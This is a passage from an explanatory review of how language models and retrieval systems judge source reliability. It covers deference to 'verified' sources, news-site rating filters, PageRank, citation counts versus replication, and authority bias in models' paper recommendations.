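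Both models were tiny by current standards, with about two billion parameters. In Ravikiran and Vohra's test, the much larger Gemma-4-31B almost never followed a source that the prompt described as right 20% of the time, so the problem may shrink as models grow. But Qwen3-32B, which is about the same size as Gemma-4-31B, followed such a source in more than a quarter of cases.

### Misjudging a source or failing to use the judgement

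A model may give a source the wrong weight because it misjudged the source, or because it judged the source correctly but failed to act on that judgement. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduces Learn2Discern, a benchmark that can separate these faults. The model answers a question with a numerical answer, is told that a named news site gives a certain figure, and answers again. The site's figure is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites are real and differ in popularity and in a reliability score combined from several rating services.

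Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, a site's reliability had almost no effect on how far the models moved their answers. The correlation was 0.03, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship, compared with 0.07 for a site's popularity. When a more reliable and a less reliable site made similar claims, the models moved their answers further for the more reliable one only 51–52% of the time. Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that improved their answers, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

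To find out why, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site's reliability before answering again. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the actual reliability scores, so the models knew something about the sites but made many mistakes. The movement in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so the models used those ratings only partly. Because of both faults, the correlation between movement and actual reliability was just 0.089.

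Making better use of a model's ratings would also give any bias in them more influence. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (2026) found that three models' ratings of 47 American and German outlets closely matched those of experts. Of the public's views on the American outlets, those of the centre-left were closest to the models' ratings.

These weak effects are compatible with the strong preference for government agencies over social media users. The name of a civil registry shows what kind of source it is, whereas a model has to remember which of two news sites is more reliable. Learn2Discern also assigns true and false figures to sites without regard to their reliability, so a model can't improve its accuracy in this test by discounting the unreliable ones. The test measures only whether models follow a principle that most of the 299 American users surveyed endorsed.

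Models do better when the prompt contains the source's track record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) showed six models 20 weeks of river forecasts by two invented villagers, one right 18 times and the other 10 times. All six gave more credence to new forecasts from the more accurate villager, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale. Five also gave more credence to his explanations of other natural events, such as a summer fever.

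The models trusted the accurate villager less when he said that a river spirit had told him the levels. His advantage on natural explanations was about 5 to 18 points smaller than when he read the levels from a measuring post, although his record was the same. His belief in spirits is some reason to doubt his other explanations, but GPT-5 went as far as giving slightly more credence to the villager who had been right only half the time.

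### Instructions to be more careful

Prompts can make a model more sceptical without making it better at judging evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity and one disagreed with the rest. They measured how far each model's estimate moved toward the dissenter's, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full agreement). Adding a plausible method and valid statistics greatly increased the dissenter's influence. Mathematically impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much as valid ones did.

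Asking the models to evaluate all sources critically made little difference. A checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for reduced the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.67 to 0.28, but it also reduced the influence of valid statistics from 0.68 to 0.50. Pradhan and Goley conclude that none of their prompts produced selective judgement. GPT-5.4 came closest, as the influence of impossible statistics fell by 0.22 and that of valid ones by 0.04.

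In the Learn2Discern experiments, asking a model to rate the source first made its answers somewhat more sensitive to the source's reliability. Telling the model to combine its existing belief with the new evidence in proportion to that reliability also increased this sensitivity, but it made the model change its answers too readily and abandon correct ones more often.

Developers' written guidance on model behaviour is more general. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, organises its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. It asks models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. These values count against both repeating planted falsehoods and ignoring accurate reports, but they are too general to determine how much weight a blog should get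 against a government page.

### Too much trust and too little in the same model

The same model can give too much weight to some sources and too little to others. Qwen3.5-27B was one of the models that abandoned at least 45% of their correct answers when a "verified source" contradicted them. In the shopping experiment, it selected the same product 43.7 percentage points more often under the name of a shop it preferred than under the name of one it avoided.

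Making such a model more sceptical of everything would make it defer less to false authorities but neglect weak sources even more. Suppose it treats the county's bridge register as 97% reliable when the true figure is 90%, and each walker as 52% reliable when the true figure is 65%. The register then gets a weight of 3.48 instead of 2.20, and each walker gets 0.08 instead of 0.62, so the register's weight needs to fall and the walkers' weights need to rise. Halving all the weights would bring the register closer to its proper value, at 1.74, but would leave each walker with only 0.04.

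Song and colleagues measured the harm of dismissing weak sources most directly, by counting how often models chose a worse item from a preferred site over a better one. Pradhan and Goley directly measured valid evidence losing influence, but a sceptical prompt caused this, not the source's low standing. The experiments by Schuster and colleagues and by Guan used invented claims with no correct answer, so they only imply that models would reject true statements from weak sources.

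The tests of wrong "verified" notes and untrustworthy documents measure only excessive trust. Ravikiran and Vohra included correct answers from experts and majorities, but not from the student, their low-status source. Learn2Discern attributes true figures to unreliable news sites, but its main results combine these with false figures and with figures from reliable sites.

Analyzing the true figures separately would show how often a model rejects a correct statement because an unreliable site made it. The overall correlation of 0.03 suggests that the difference between news sites would be small. The difference could be much larger between a government agency and an anonymous account, where Schuster and colleagues found clear preferences.

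## Site ratings and misinformation filters

Language models are poor at telling reliable news sites from unreliable ones, so some designers supply the models with site ratings from outside organisations. Each rating covers a whole site, so a filter built on it treats every article on the site alike, including those the raters never read.

### From criteria to a block

NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news websites, scores each site from 0 to 100. According to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, a site gets all or none of the points for each criterion.

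| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives their background or contact details | 5 |

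NewsGuard calls sites that score below 60 unreliable. It used to mark sites red below that cutoff and green above it, but its *Note to Users* announced that the score would replace the colors. Researchers still use the cutoff. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, for example, counts every site below 60 as unreliable. With one more rule, such as "drop all pages from unreliable sites", an AI system would accept or reject an article based on nine judgements about its site.

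With NewsGuard's pass mark of 60 points, a less accurate site can pass while a more accurate one fails. A site that fails only the two heaviest criteria, both about accuracy, scores exactly 60, while a site that publishes nothing false scores 57.5 if it posts no corrections, mixes news with opinion and doesn't name its owner, editor or writers. Few real sites are this extreme, but half of the 100 points depend on editorial procedures and disclosure. A careful small site can lose 12.5 points because NewsGuard found no correction in the past year. A researcher quoted in Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* explains that smaller partisan sites score lower because they tend to lack editorial practices and transparency measures.

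Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating organisation, reads at least 10 headlines and five full stories from each site. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* bases 40% of the factual score on failed fact checks, 25% on sourcing, 25% on transparency and 10% on one-sidedness. It counts failed fact checks over five years without dividing by the number of stories. Three uncorrected failures therefore cost a site the same whether it published 100 stories or 100,000. This favors small sites, which have fewer chances to fail, but the next step favors large ones:

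credibility = factual record (0 to 4) + lack of political bias (0 to 3) + traffic (0 to 2) + age (0 or 1) − press restrictions (0 to 2)

A site whose points total 2 or less is rated as having low credibility. Suppose two sites both have a "mixed" factual record, worth 1 point, and a clear political leaning, also worth 1 point. If one is new and has few readers, its total is 2, which is low credibility. If the other is over ten years old and gets more than 3 million page views a month, its total is 5, which is medium. A filter that removes low-credibility sites would drop only the small one, although the raters found the two equally factual. An outlet in a country with heavy censorship loses one or two points because of its location.

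### True articles on low-rated sites and misleading ones on high-rated sites

A site filter wrongly blocks true articles on low-rated sites and admits misleading articles on high-rated ones. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) point out in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* that low-rated sites often reprint stories from better sources such as the Associated Press. Blocking a reprint does little harm if the system can still find the original, so the main loss is the site's own accurate reporting. Media Bias/Fact Check states that the sites it calls questionable "require fact-checking on an article-by-article basis", which a site filter does not do.

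Site ratings can also let false claims through, and this error is harder to notice. *Realtime user ratings as a strategy for combatting misinformation* cites a list of 98 sites that experts agree produce false, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan news, and notes that such a list misses falsehoods on sites that only occasionally err. NewsGuard's most heavily weighted criterion also allows occasional errors, because a site fails it only if false content reaches a significant level.

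To count both errors, researchers would have to fact-check a sample of articles without seeing the site ratings. Suppose they find that 18 of 900 articles from high-rated sites are misleading, as are 60 of 100 from low-rated sites. The ratings rank the two groups correctly, since 2% of the first group and 60% of the second are misleading. But a filter that blocks low-rated sites would block 40 true articles along with the 60 misleading ones, and would let 18 misleading articles through.

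Many studies can't detect these errors because they define an article's quality by its site's rating. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* classified posts on seven social media platforms by the sites they linked to. Under that definition, a true article on a low-rated site is low-quality, so discounting it never counts as an error. Counting these errors properly would require the kind of data in Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, which combines site ratings with assessments of individual pages.

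How much it matters to reject reliable news or accept misinformation depends on how common misinformation is. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) simulated a score that rises when people accept reliable news and falls when they accept misinformation, in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* Because misinformation is a small part of the news people see, getting them to accept a little more of the reliable news improved the score more than getting them to reject misinformation.

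The same reasoning applies to a filter. If 5% of the articles are false and readers accept 30% of those, a filter that rejects every false article improves the score by 1.5 points. That gain would disappear if the filter also lowered acceptance of reliable articles by about 1.6 percentage points, say from 60% to 58.4%. If an attacker raised the share of false articles to 30%, the filter could lower acceptance of reliable articles by almost 13 points before it did more harm than good. A filter may therefore be worth using on questions that attackers target, but not on the rest. The calculation treats accepting a falsehood and missing a truth as equally harmful, which is wrong for subjects such as drug doses.

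### Why people rate sites anyway

Rating sites takes much less work than checking articles. Lin and colleagues note that fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what appears online each day. A site rating also applies to an article as soon as it is published, whereas evaluating articles directly would probably cause delays for new content, according to Nieman Lab.

A site rating is also hard to manipulate one article at a time. An attacker can make a planted claim more fluent to get past a filter that judges the text, but better wording doesn't change the site's score, so the attacker would have to place the article on a well-rated site.

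These advantages matter most when someone is measuring large amounts of news. A researcher comparing how much low-quality news two groups read can tolerate some misclassified articles, as long as the errors affect both groups about equally. But a walker asking an AI system about one footbridge gets no benefit from errors canceling out across thousands of other articles.

### Agreement between raters

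Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 sites. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. After the researchers estimated the missing ratings, one measure of overall quality accounted for 68% of the variation. The experts evidently agree on much of the ranking, despite using different criteria. Lin and colleagues say this suggests the differences in quality may be real, but acknowledge that combining the sets would not remove a bias that all the sets share.

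A filter's results depend on both the ranking and the cutoff. The table shows four sets of ratings, rescaled from 0 (lowest quality) to 1 (highest quality).

| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Panel of fact-checkers | Lasser and colleagues' list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

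A filter with a cutoff of 0.60 would block all three sites if it used the fact-checkers' ratings and none if it used Ad Fontes Media's. Across all the sites each had rated, 80% of the fact-checkers' scores fell below 0.60, compared with 29% of Ad Fontes Media's. Part of this difference comes from the choice of sites, since about two thirds of the fact-checkers' 60 were hyperpartisan or fake-news sites. But an operator who switches from one set of ratings to another without changing the cutoff will still block different outlets.

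### Sites that nobody has rated

When Lin and colleagues collected the ratings, NewsGuard had rated 8,178 of the sites and Media Bias/Fact Check 3,216, but only 1,691 appeared in both sets. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* now gives a total of more than 35,000 sources, which it says account for over 95% of online engagement with news. Because that percentage measures engagement, thousands of little-read sites could be missing without changing it much.

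Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* lists 9,850 active sources as of July 2026, drawn from user submissions and the organisation's own research. Little-known sites are less likely to be submitted. The organisation describes its method as tailored mainly to American politics and warns that some of its bias labels may not apply in other countries. The process favours sites that Americans notice, though the total doesn't show what share of small, local or non-English outlets has a rating.

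A filter that gives unrated sites a score of zero, as the TREC entry did, would remove the retired surveyor's blog even though no one had found an error in it.

### Asking the public

Crowd ratings could cover more sites, because ordinary readers are easier to recruit than professional fact-checkers. Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked 1,010 Americans in one survey and 970 in another how much they trusted 60 news sources, and published the results as *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*. The sources were mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan sites and sites that published blatantly false stories.

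When Pennycook and Rand gave Democrats' and Republicans' ratings equal weight, the crowd rated every mainstream source but one higher than every hyperpartisan or fake-news site in both surveys. These balanced ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

Much of this success came from people distrusting sites they didn't know. Leaving out ratings from people who didn't know a source made the crowd far less accurate, because those who knew the fringe sites were often their fans. CJR's *New study finds trust in traditional media (mostly) transcends partisanship* (2019) reports that, on a scale from 0 to 1, Republicans gave an average of 0.45 to the hyperpartisan sites they knew and 0.40 to the mainstream outlets they knew. Democrats gave averages of 0.38 and 0.57, respectively.

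Unfamiliarity with a site was a useful warning sign partly because of which sites the study tested. The mainstream outlets were high-profile, according to MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?*. The study had no separate group of little-known outlets with good standards, so its results can't be used to judge how accurately a crowd would rate them. Rand acknowledges in Walsh's *Crowdsourced ratings of online news quality may actually work* that the method could create a hurdle for high-quality publications that are new or serve a niche audience. He suggests showing raters a sample of an unfamiliar outlet's articles before they rate it.

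*Influence of unknown media on public opinion* offers some support for this remedy. It found that people tended to avoid unknown outlets but judged their credibility charitably. If that also holds for raters who have read a sample, a good local site might get a decent score, but so might a bad one. Peterson, Darr and colleagues, in *Can Americans’ trust in local news be trusted?*, found that people use a local name as a shortcut, and trust unreliable sites that signal a local focus more than high-quality sites that don't. Media Bias/Fact Check has documented more than 1,000 sites from politically connected networks, many of which imitate local journalism.

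Pennycook and Rand propose penalizing only the least trusted sites, without ranking the good ones. This would protect a mainstream outlet that one party dislikes. But if raters distrust whatever they don't recognize, an unknown but accurate outlet would fall into the penalized group with the fake-news sites. Rand also warns that raters must be chosen at random, since people could easily manipulate a system that let anyone vote.

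### Fact-checking with outlet ratings

Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested whether outlet ratings help an AI system check claims. They turned 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false into yes-or-no questions and collected the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 found both supporting and opposing pages for 611 of the questions, which became the main test.

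The ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, and the researchers tried them at three points in the system:

1. **Filtering.** The system removes pages from outlets with low credibility before it ranks the evidence.
2. **Ranking.** Each paragraph gets a score of relevance + 0.8 × credibility, and the model reads the top five. In a stricter version, credibility below 0.3 becomes 0 and everything else becomes 1, so outlets at 0.29 and 0.31 end up 0.8 points apart.
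3. **Answering.** The model reads a description of the outlet beside each paragraph and decides for itself how much weight to give it.

The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly without writing out its reasoning. The ranking row uses the milder formula. The last row is derived from the share of questions whose right answer was "no" (486 of 611).

| Use of outlet ratings | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2 | Mistral |
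|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| Filtering, expert ratings only | 71.5 | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| Filtering, with automatic ratings for unrated outlets | 67.1 | 78.1 | 75.5 |
| Ranking, expert ratings only | 67.8 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Description shown to the model, expert ratings only | 73.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 |
| Answering "no" every time | 79.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 |

Showing a model the outlet's background raised its accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points. Filtering with expert ratings changed the number of correct answers by at most one, and ranking by credibility lowered accuracy for all three models. Ge and colleagues suggest that the most credible outlets didn't always have the most relevant evidence, and that filtering can remove important counterevidence. All three models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, though GPT-4o showed no clear advantage over them.

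The results also include a rare test of extending a filter to unrated outlets. A language model wrote a background description of each outlet from article titles, Wikipedia and 42 web searches, and the system turned it into a rating. The instructions in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* allowed a rating of "low" when there was "virtually no information" about an outlet, so an honest site could be rated low just for being obscure. On an existing set of rated outlets, the automatic ratings were right 70% of the time. Filtering with them lowered Llama-3.1's score by 4.3 points and Mistral's by 2.1. The experiment doesn't show how much of this drop came from filtering out true statements on obscure sites.

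Automatic ratings can also be too high. One question was whether the British deficit had fallen under the Conservatives. The correct answer was yes, supported by data from the fact-checking charity Full Fact. The model answered no because it relied on another site, Tax Research UK, which the system had wrongly rated as highly reliable.

Because most of the claims were false, a system could score well by rejecting nearly everything. Ge and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which weights performance on true and false claims equally. They describe a 10-point gain for Llama-3.1 in the text, but in their results table, its direct-answer score rose only from 66.1 to 68.0 when it was shown the outlet's background.

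Neither measure separates out true claims whose support came from low-rated outlets. Errors on these claims could easily go unnoticed in the overall accuracy, because the main test had only 125 true claims. The dataset records each page's position on the claim, and the researchers have the outlet ratings and the correct answers, so they could count these cases without a new experiment.

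## Ranking by citations and popularity

Links and citations let a system score pages and papers that no rating organisation has examined. Authors add them for their own reasons, so a system can collect the counts with little effort, and they cover far more of the web than a team of journalists could. They measure how much attention a page or paper has received, which may have little to do with its accuracy.

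### PageRank on four pages

The best-known score of this kind is PageRank, which Google was the first search engine to use as its main ranking measure. A page scores well if many pages link to it, and links from high-scoring pages usually add more. Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, give the formula as

PR(p) = d + (1 − d) × [PR(p₁)/c₁ + … + PR(pₘ)/cₘ]

p₁ to pₘ are the pages that link to p, and each c is the number of outgoing links on the corresponding page, so a page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. The constant d is the chance that someone browsing at random jumps to an unrelated page instead of following a link. Many other descriptions use d for the chance of following a link. The system starts every page at 1, recalculates all the scores, and repeats until they stop changing.

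Suppose the web consists of four pages that mention the footbridge, and d is 0.3, the value Cho and Roy used. The surveyor has just published his post about the closure. In it, he links to the county's tourist page to warn readers that the page is out of date.

| Page | Links to | Score | Score if the newspaper also links to the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| County tourist page | Newspaper | 1.54 | 1.46 |
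| Newspaper | Tourist page, walking club | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| Walking club | Tourist page | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Surveyor's new post | Tourist page | 0.30 | 0.61 |

The post is the only page with correct information about the bridge, but it gets the lowest score the formula allows because nobody has linked to it yet. Its link to the page it corrects adds 0.21 (0.7 × 0.30) to that page's score, since the formula counts links the same way whether they warn or recommend. One link from the newspaper would double the post's score and lower the other three, because the four scores always add up to 4.

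Search engines combine PageRank with other signals, such as whether the query's words appear in the title. Google already used more than 100 signals in 2004. But any ranking that gives weight to existing links puts new pages at a disadvantage, however accurate they are. Pandey, Roy and colleagues point out in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* that popularity correlates only very weakly with quality among new pages that have few visits or links, and they propose adding some randomness to the ranking.

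### How popularity sustains itself

People can only link to pages they have found, and they mostly find pages that rank high. Those pages then gain more links and keep ranking high, while low-ranked pages get few readers who could link to them.

Cho and Roy downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared 7.8 million pages that appeared in both snapshots. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start received more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% received almost none.

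This doesn't show how much of the difference search engines caused, because people who only follow links also tend to arrive at well-linked pages. Cho and Roy therefore compared a mathematical model in which people find pages only by following links with one in which they find them only through a search engine that ranks by popularity. A new page took 60 times as long to become popular in the second model. The figure is a prediction from two extreme assumptions, and nobody has observed a delay of that size.

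*Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* tested the theory against data on visits. Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) estimated links and traffic for 28,164 sites, most of them chosen at random. If people only followed links, a site with ten times as many links should get about ten times as much traffic. Popularity-based search should widen the gap, because sites with more links rank higher and clicks fall steeply with each step down the results. The table converts the published exponents into the traffic advantage of a site with ten times as many links.

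| How people find sites | Traffic grows as links to the power of | Advantage from ten times the links |
|---|---|---|
| Following links only | 1 | 10 times |
| Search, with Cho and Roy's estimates | 2.25 | 178 times |
| Search, with Fortunato and colleagues' estimates | 1.8 | 63 times |
| Observed, over part of the range | 0.8 | 6 times |

Well-linked sites still got more visits, but their advantage was smaller than either theory predicted. Fortunato and colleagues attribute this to how specific people's searches are. A post about one footbridge might rank ten-millionth on the whole web, but if only three pages mention the bridge, the post can't rank lower than third in a search for it. When the researchers added the size of real result lists to their model, it closely reproduced the traffic data.

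They acknowledge other possible explanations, including that people may prefer to link to pages that search engines don't already put at the top. Their traffic data came from users of one browser toolbar and included visits that didn't start with a search. The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because Cho and Roy's middle group, between the 60th and 80th percentiles, gained more links than the top group in proportion to the links it already had.

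*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), a study of news readers, also found attention spreading out. Readers who had generative AI search shifted toward less popular topics. Their queries didn't cause the shift, because the queries leaned slightly toward popular topics. For the same query, the articles offered were about equally popular with and without the AI search.

The surveyor's post therefore has the best chance of being read when the question is specific and few pages match it. If 40 old hiking guides also mention the bridge, an AI system that reads only the top ten results may never reach the post. Someone doing the search themselves could keep scrolling, but a user who receives a finished answer has little reason to look for the pages the system skipped.

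### Accurate sites with few links

More popular pages might still be more likely to be right, in which case their advantage would help users. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google compared sites' popularity with their accuracy. They scored accuracy as the share of a site's factual statements that were correct, using 2.8 billion statements that software had extracted from the web, such as a person's nationality.

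Like RA-RAG's loop, the method alternates between estimating which statements are true and which sites are accurate. It must also distinguish a site's errors from the far more common errors of the extraction software. In the paper's example, five programs extract Barack Obama's nationality from eight pages. They report "USA" and "Kenya" 12 times each, although four pages give USA and only two give Kenya. The system breaks the tie by giving less weight to the two programs that make most of the mistakes.

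Dong and colleagues plotted the accuracy scores of 2,000 randomly selected websites against their PageRank and found the two "almost orthogonal", or almost unrelated. To check the high accuracy scores, they took 100 sites that scored above 0.9 and examined ten statements from each by hand. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy, and only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

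Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy. Forums often had low accuracy scores too. One answer on Yahoo Answers gave Catherine Zeta-Jones's home country as New Zealand, though she was born in Wales.

The plot of 2,000 sites suggests that PageRank barely predicts this kind of accuracy in either direction. It is better evidence than the count of 20 out of 85, which can't show whether accurate sites rank lower than inaccurate ones unless we also know what share of all sites exceed 0.5.

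The system checked only simple facts that software could extract and compare across sites, so a site could give every film star's birthplace correctly and still publish bad medical advice. The system also couldn't detect copying on this scale, so a site that copied its facts from a good database would score as well as the database.

Accuracy scores can't replace PageRank on their own either. The system extracted at least five usable statements from only 5.6 million of 26 million websites, so the other 78% had no meaningful accuracy score. The surveyor's blog, which PageRank scores low, would probably be among them, since few databases cover footbridge closures.

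PageRank still offers some protection against planted pages. But if PageRank has almost no relationship to accuracy on a given subject, penalizing honest sites for low PageRank would remove true statements about as often as false ones.

### Citations of findings that don't replicate

Scientific citations could be a better guide than links, because researchers know their subject and are supposed to read what they cite. Shen and colleagues suggested citation counts as a possible reliability weight for retrieved documents. One way to test the idea is to repeat published studies and check whether highly cited ones replicate more often.

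*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers from three projects that had repeated experiments in psychology, economics, and the journals Nature and Science. A finding counted as replicated if the new experiment produced a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Papers whose findings replicated had on average 153 fewer citations than those whose findings did not. The gap was about 16 citations a year, and it didn't change noticeably after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations of the failed findings acknowledged that they had not replicated.

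Experts who bet on the outcomes beforehand predicted fairly well which findings would fail to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals accept weaker evidence for more interesting results, which then attract more citations, though they couldn't test this explanation. If it is right, a system that ranks papers by citations would favor interesting claims over reliable ones.

A larger study didn't find the same disadvantage. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, examined 190 replication attempts, of which 80 succeeded. The data favored no relationship between citations and replication success over some relationship by about 13 to 1. The studies may disagree partly because Dougherty and Horne used the logarithm of the citation count, which gives a few extremely popular papers less influence than they have in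 Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's comparison of average counts.

Dougherty and Horne also checked the statistics in more than 45,000 articles. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent articles receive. Errors serious enough to change a conclusion affected about 4% of tests in journals with the lowest impact factors and just under 2% in those with the highest. The strength of the statistical evidence was slightly worse in high-impact journals. Both effects were too small to be much help in judging an individual paper.

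Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) found in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* that papers were cited less after they failed to replicate. They followed 228 papers and compared each one's citations after the failure with the number its earlier trend predicted. The average fell from about 24 to 21 a year, a drop of 14%, and the decline grew over time. Other developments in psychology could also have contributed, because the replicated papers were not chosen at random.

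A drop of this size would hardly affect a ranking based on total citations. A ten-year-old paper with 240 citations would have 345 after another five years at the lower rate, compared with 360 at the old one. A correction published in the meantime would start from zero. A count of recent citations would show the drop sooner, but a system would still have to read the citing papers to find out whether they support or criticize the paper.

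The pattern also depends on the field. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that reproducible models received an average of 3.4 more citations, or about 30% more, in data from 2013 to 2020. This might be because researchers who want to build on a model need one that works. Rerunning a model is also a different test from repeating an experiment on new people.

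Highly cited studies often have no replication to consult. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 such studies and found an eligible replication for only 24. Publication in a prominent journal isn't strong assurance that a result will replicate. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate claims from 164 papers in 54 well-known journals and succeeded for about half of the papers. They caution that a failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, and they didn't test a comparison group from obscure journals, which might do better or worse.

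These results give little support for using citations as a general measure of truth. They also don't justify ranking less-cited papers higher, since the negative relationship appeared in one sample of 80 papers and disappeared in a larger one.

### How models choose between papers

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models ignore citation counts and judge papers by their content. They collected 1,250 papers on 25 topics in computer science and wrote 250 research questions. For each question, they showed eight models ten papers and asked which paper best addressed it.

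The researchers kept the titles and abstracts the same but changed the details that indicate authority: the publication venue, the citation count, and the authors' institutions and h-indices. (An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) In the "flipped" version, they swapped these details between prominent and obscure papers. In the "boosted" version, they gave impressive ones to papers of middling prominence.

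Flipping the details changed 39.2% of the recommendations, and boosting changed 21.7%. Flipping affected GPT-5.4 the least (22.4%) and Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model, the most (63.2%). Some of these changes may have been random, because the models ran at their default settings, which can produce different answers to an identical prompt. Running the unchanged prompts twice would show how often that happens.

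The shift in each group's share of recommendations is more convincing, because random changes alone are unlikely to explain it. "Prominent" and "obscure" here refer to the papers' real standing.

| Papers | Share of the ten candidates | Recommended with real details | Recommended with flipped details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 30% | 52.1% | 32.5% |
| Middling | 30% | 20.8% | 29.0% |
| Obscure | 20% | 11.8% | 20.2% |
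| Recent | 20% | 15.3% | 18.3% |

Prominent papers lost much of their lead when their prestigious details were removed, even though their abstracts stayed the same. Adding prestigious details had a much weaker effect. The models chose papers with added details only 1.06 times as often as chance would predict, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. When the added details did change a recommendation, the new choice had the higher authority score 68.2% of the time.

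A pilot with three small models estimated how much each detail mattered. Venue had the largest weight (0.35), followed by the authors' median h-index (0.29), their highest h-index (0.19), the paper's own citations (0.14) and institutions (0.03). The paper's citation count had a modest effect by itself, but h-indices also come from citations, and the three citation-based measures together account for 0.62 of the total. Hiding only the citation count would leave most of the authority information in place.

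### Instructions to ignore prestige

Jinadu and colleagues also tried two instructions meant to reduce the effect. In the mild version, they told the models to judge technical contribution and disregard fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts. In the stronger version, they told the models to ignore all signs of prestige and use only the abstract.

| Instruction | Explanations that mention authority | Recommendations changed by flipping |
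|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The strong instruction removed about three quarters of the references to authority but less than a third of the changed recommendations, so an operator who checked only the models' explanations would overestimate how well it worked. For boosted papers, the strong instruction lowered the rate of changed recommendations only from 21.8% to 21.0%.

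The mild instruction may have made the three most capable models worse. Their combined rate of changed recommendations rose by 3.9 points, though each model's individual increase could be due to chance. All three ran without step-by-step reasoning, so a research agent that reads the full papers and reasons about them might rely less on prestige.

### Lists of references written by models

Models show similar preferences when they suggest citations for a paper. In its review of earlier work, *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes an experiment by Algaba and colleagues in which models generating reference lists strongly favored highly cited papers and prestigious venues. The review also reports that model recommendations lean toward incremental research over work that changes a field's direction.

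Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citations from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six models write replacements. The models cited popular and older papers more often than the human authors had. (In Algaba and colleagues' experiment, the models favored recent work, so the effect of age may depend on the task.) But the models also cited authors outside the writer's circle of collaborators more often, which could bring in work the writer would have missed.

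The models preferred popular papers most strongly in citations that draw a contrast with other work, where human authors more often cited recent, specialised papers. A writer would normally use this kind of citation to mention a little-known study that contradicts a famous one. The models also cited less critically in general, so a reader who relied on their references would probably learn of fewer such disagreements.

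If researchers copy these references into their own papers, the popular works gain citations and become more likely to appear in the next list. The health-search experiment described earlier had a similar loop, because its weights for blogs changed only when a blog reached the top five.

### A preference is not yet a loss of accuracy

Jinadu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Algaba and colleagues measured which papers models choose, but their results do not show that the chosen papers were less accurate or that the papers left out would have given a user a better answer. Jinadu and colleagues had no independent judgement of which paper best answered each question, and say human checks would help separate the effect of authority from cases where the model's first choice was already poor. Liu and colleagues compared the models' choices with human authors' citations, but human authors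 also favor their friends when choosing what to cite.

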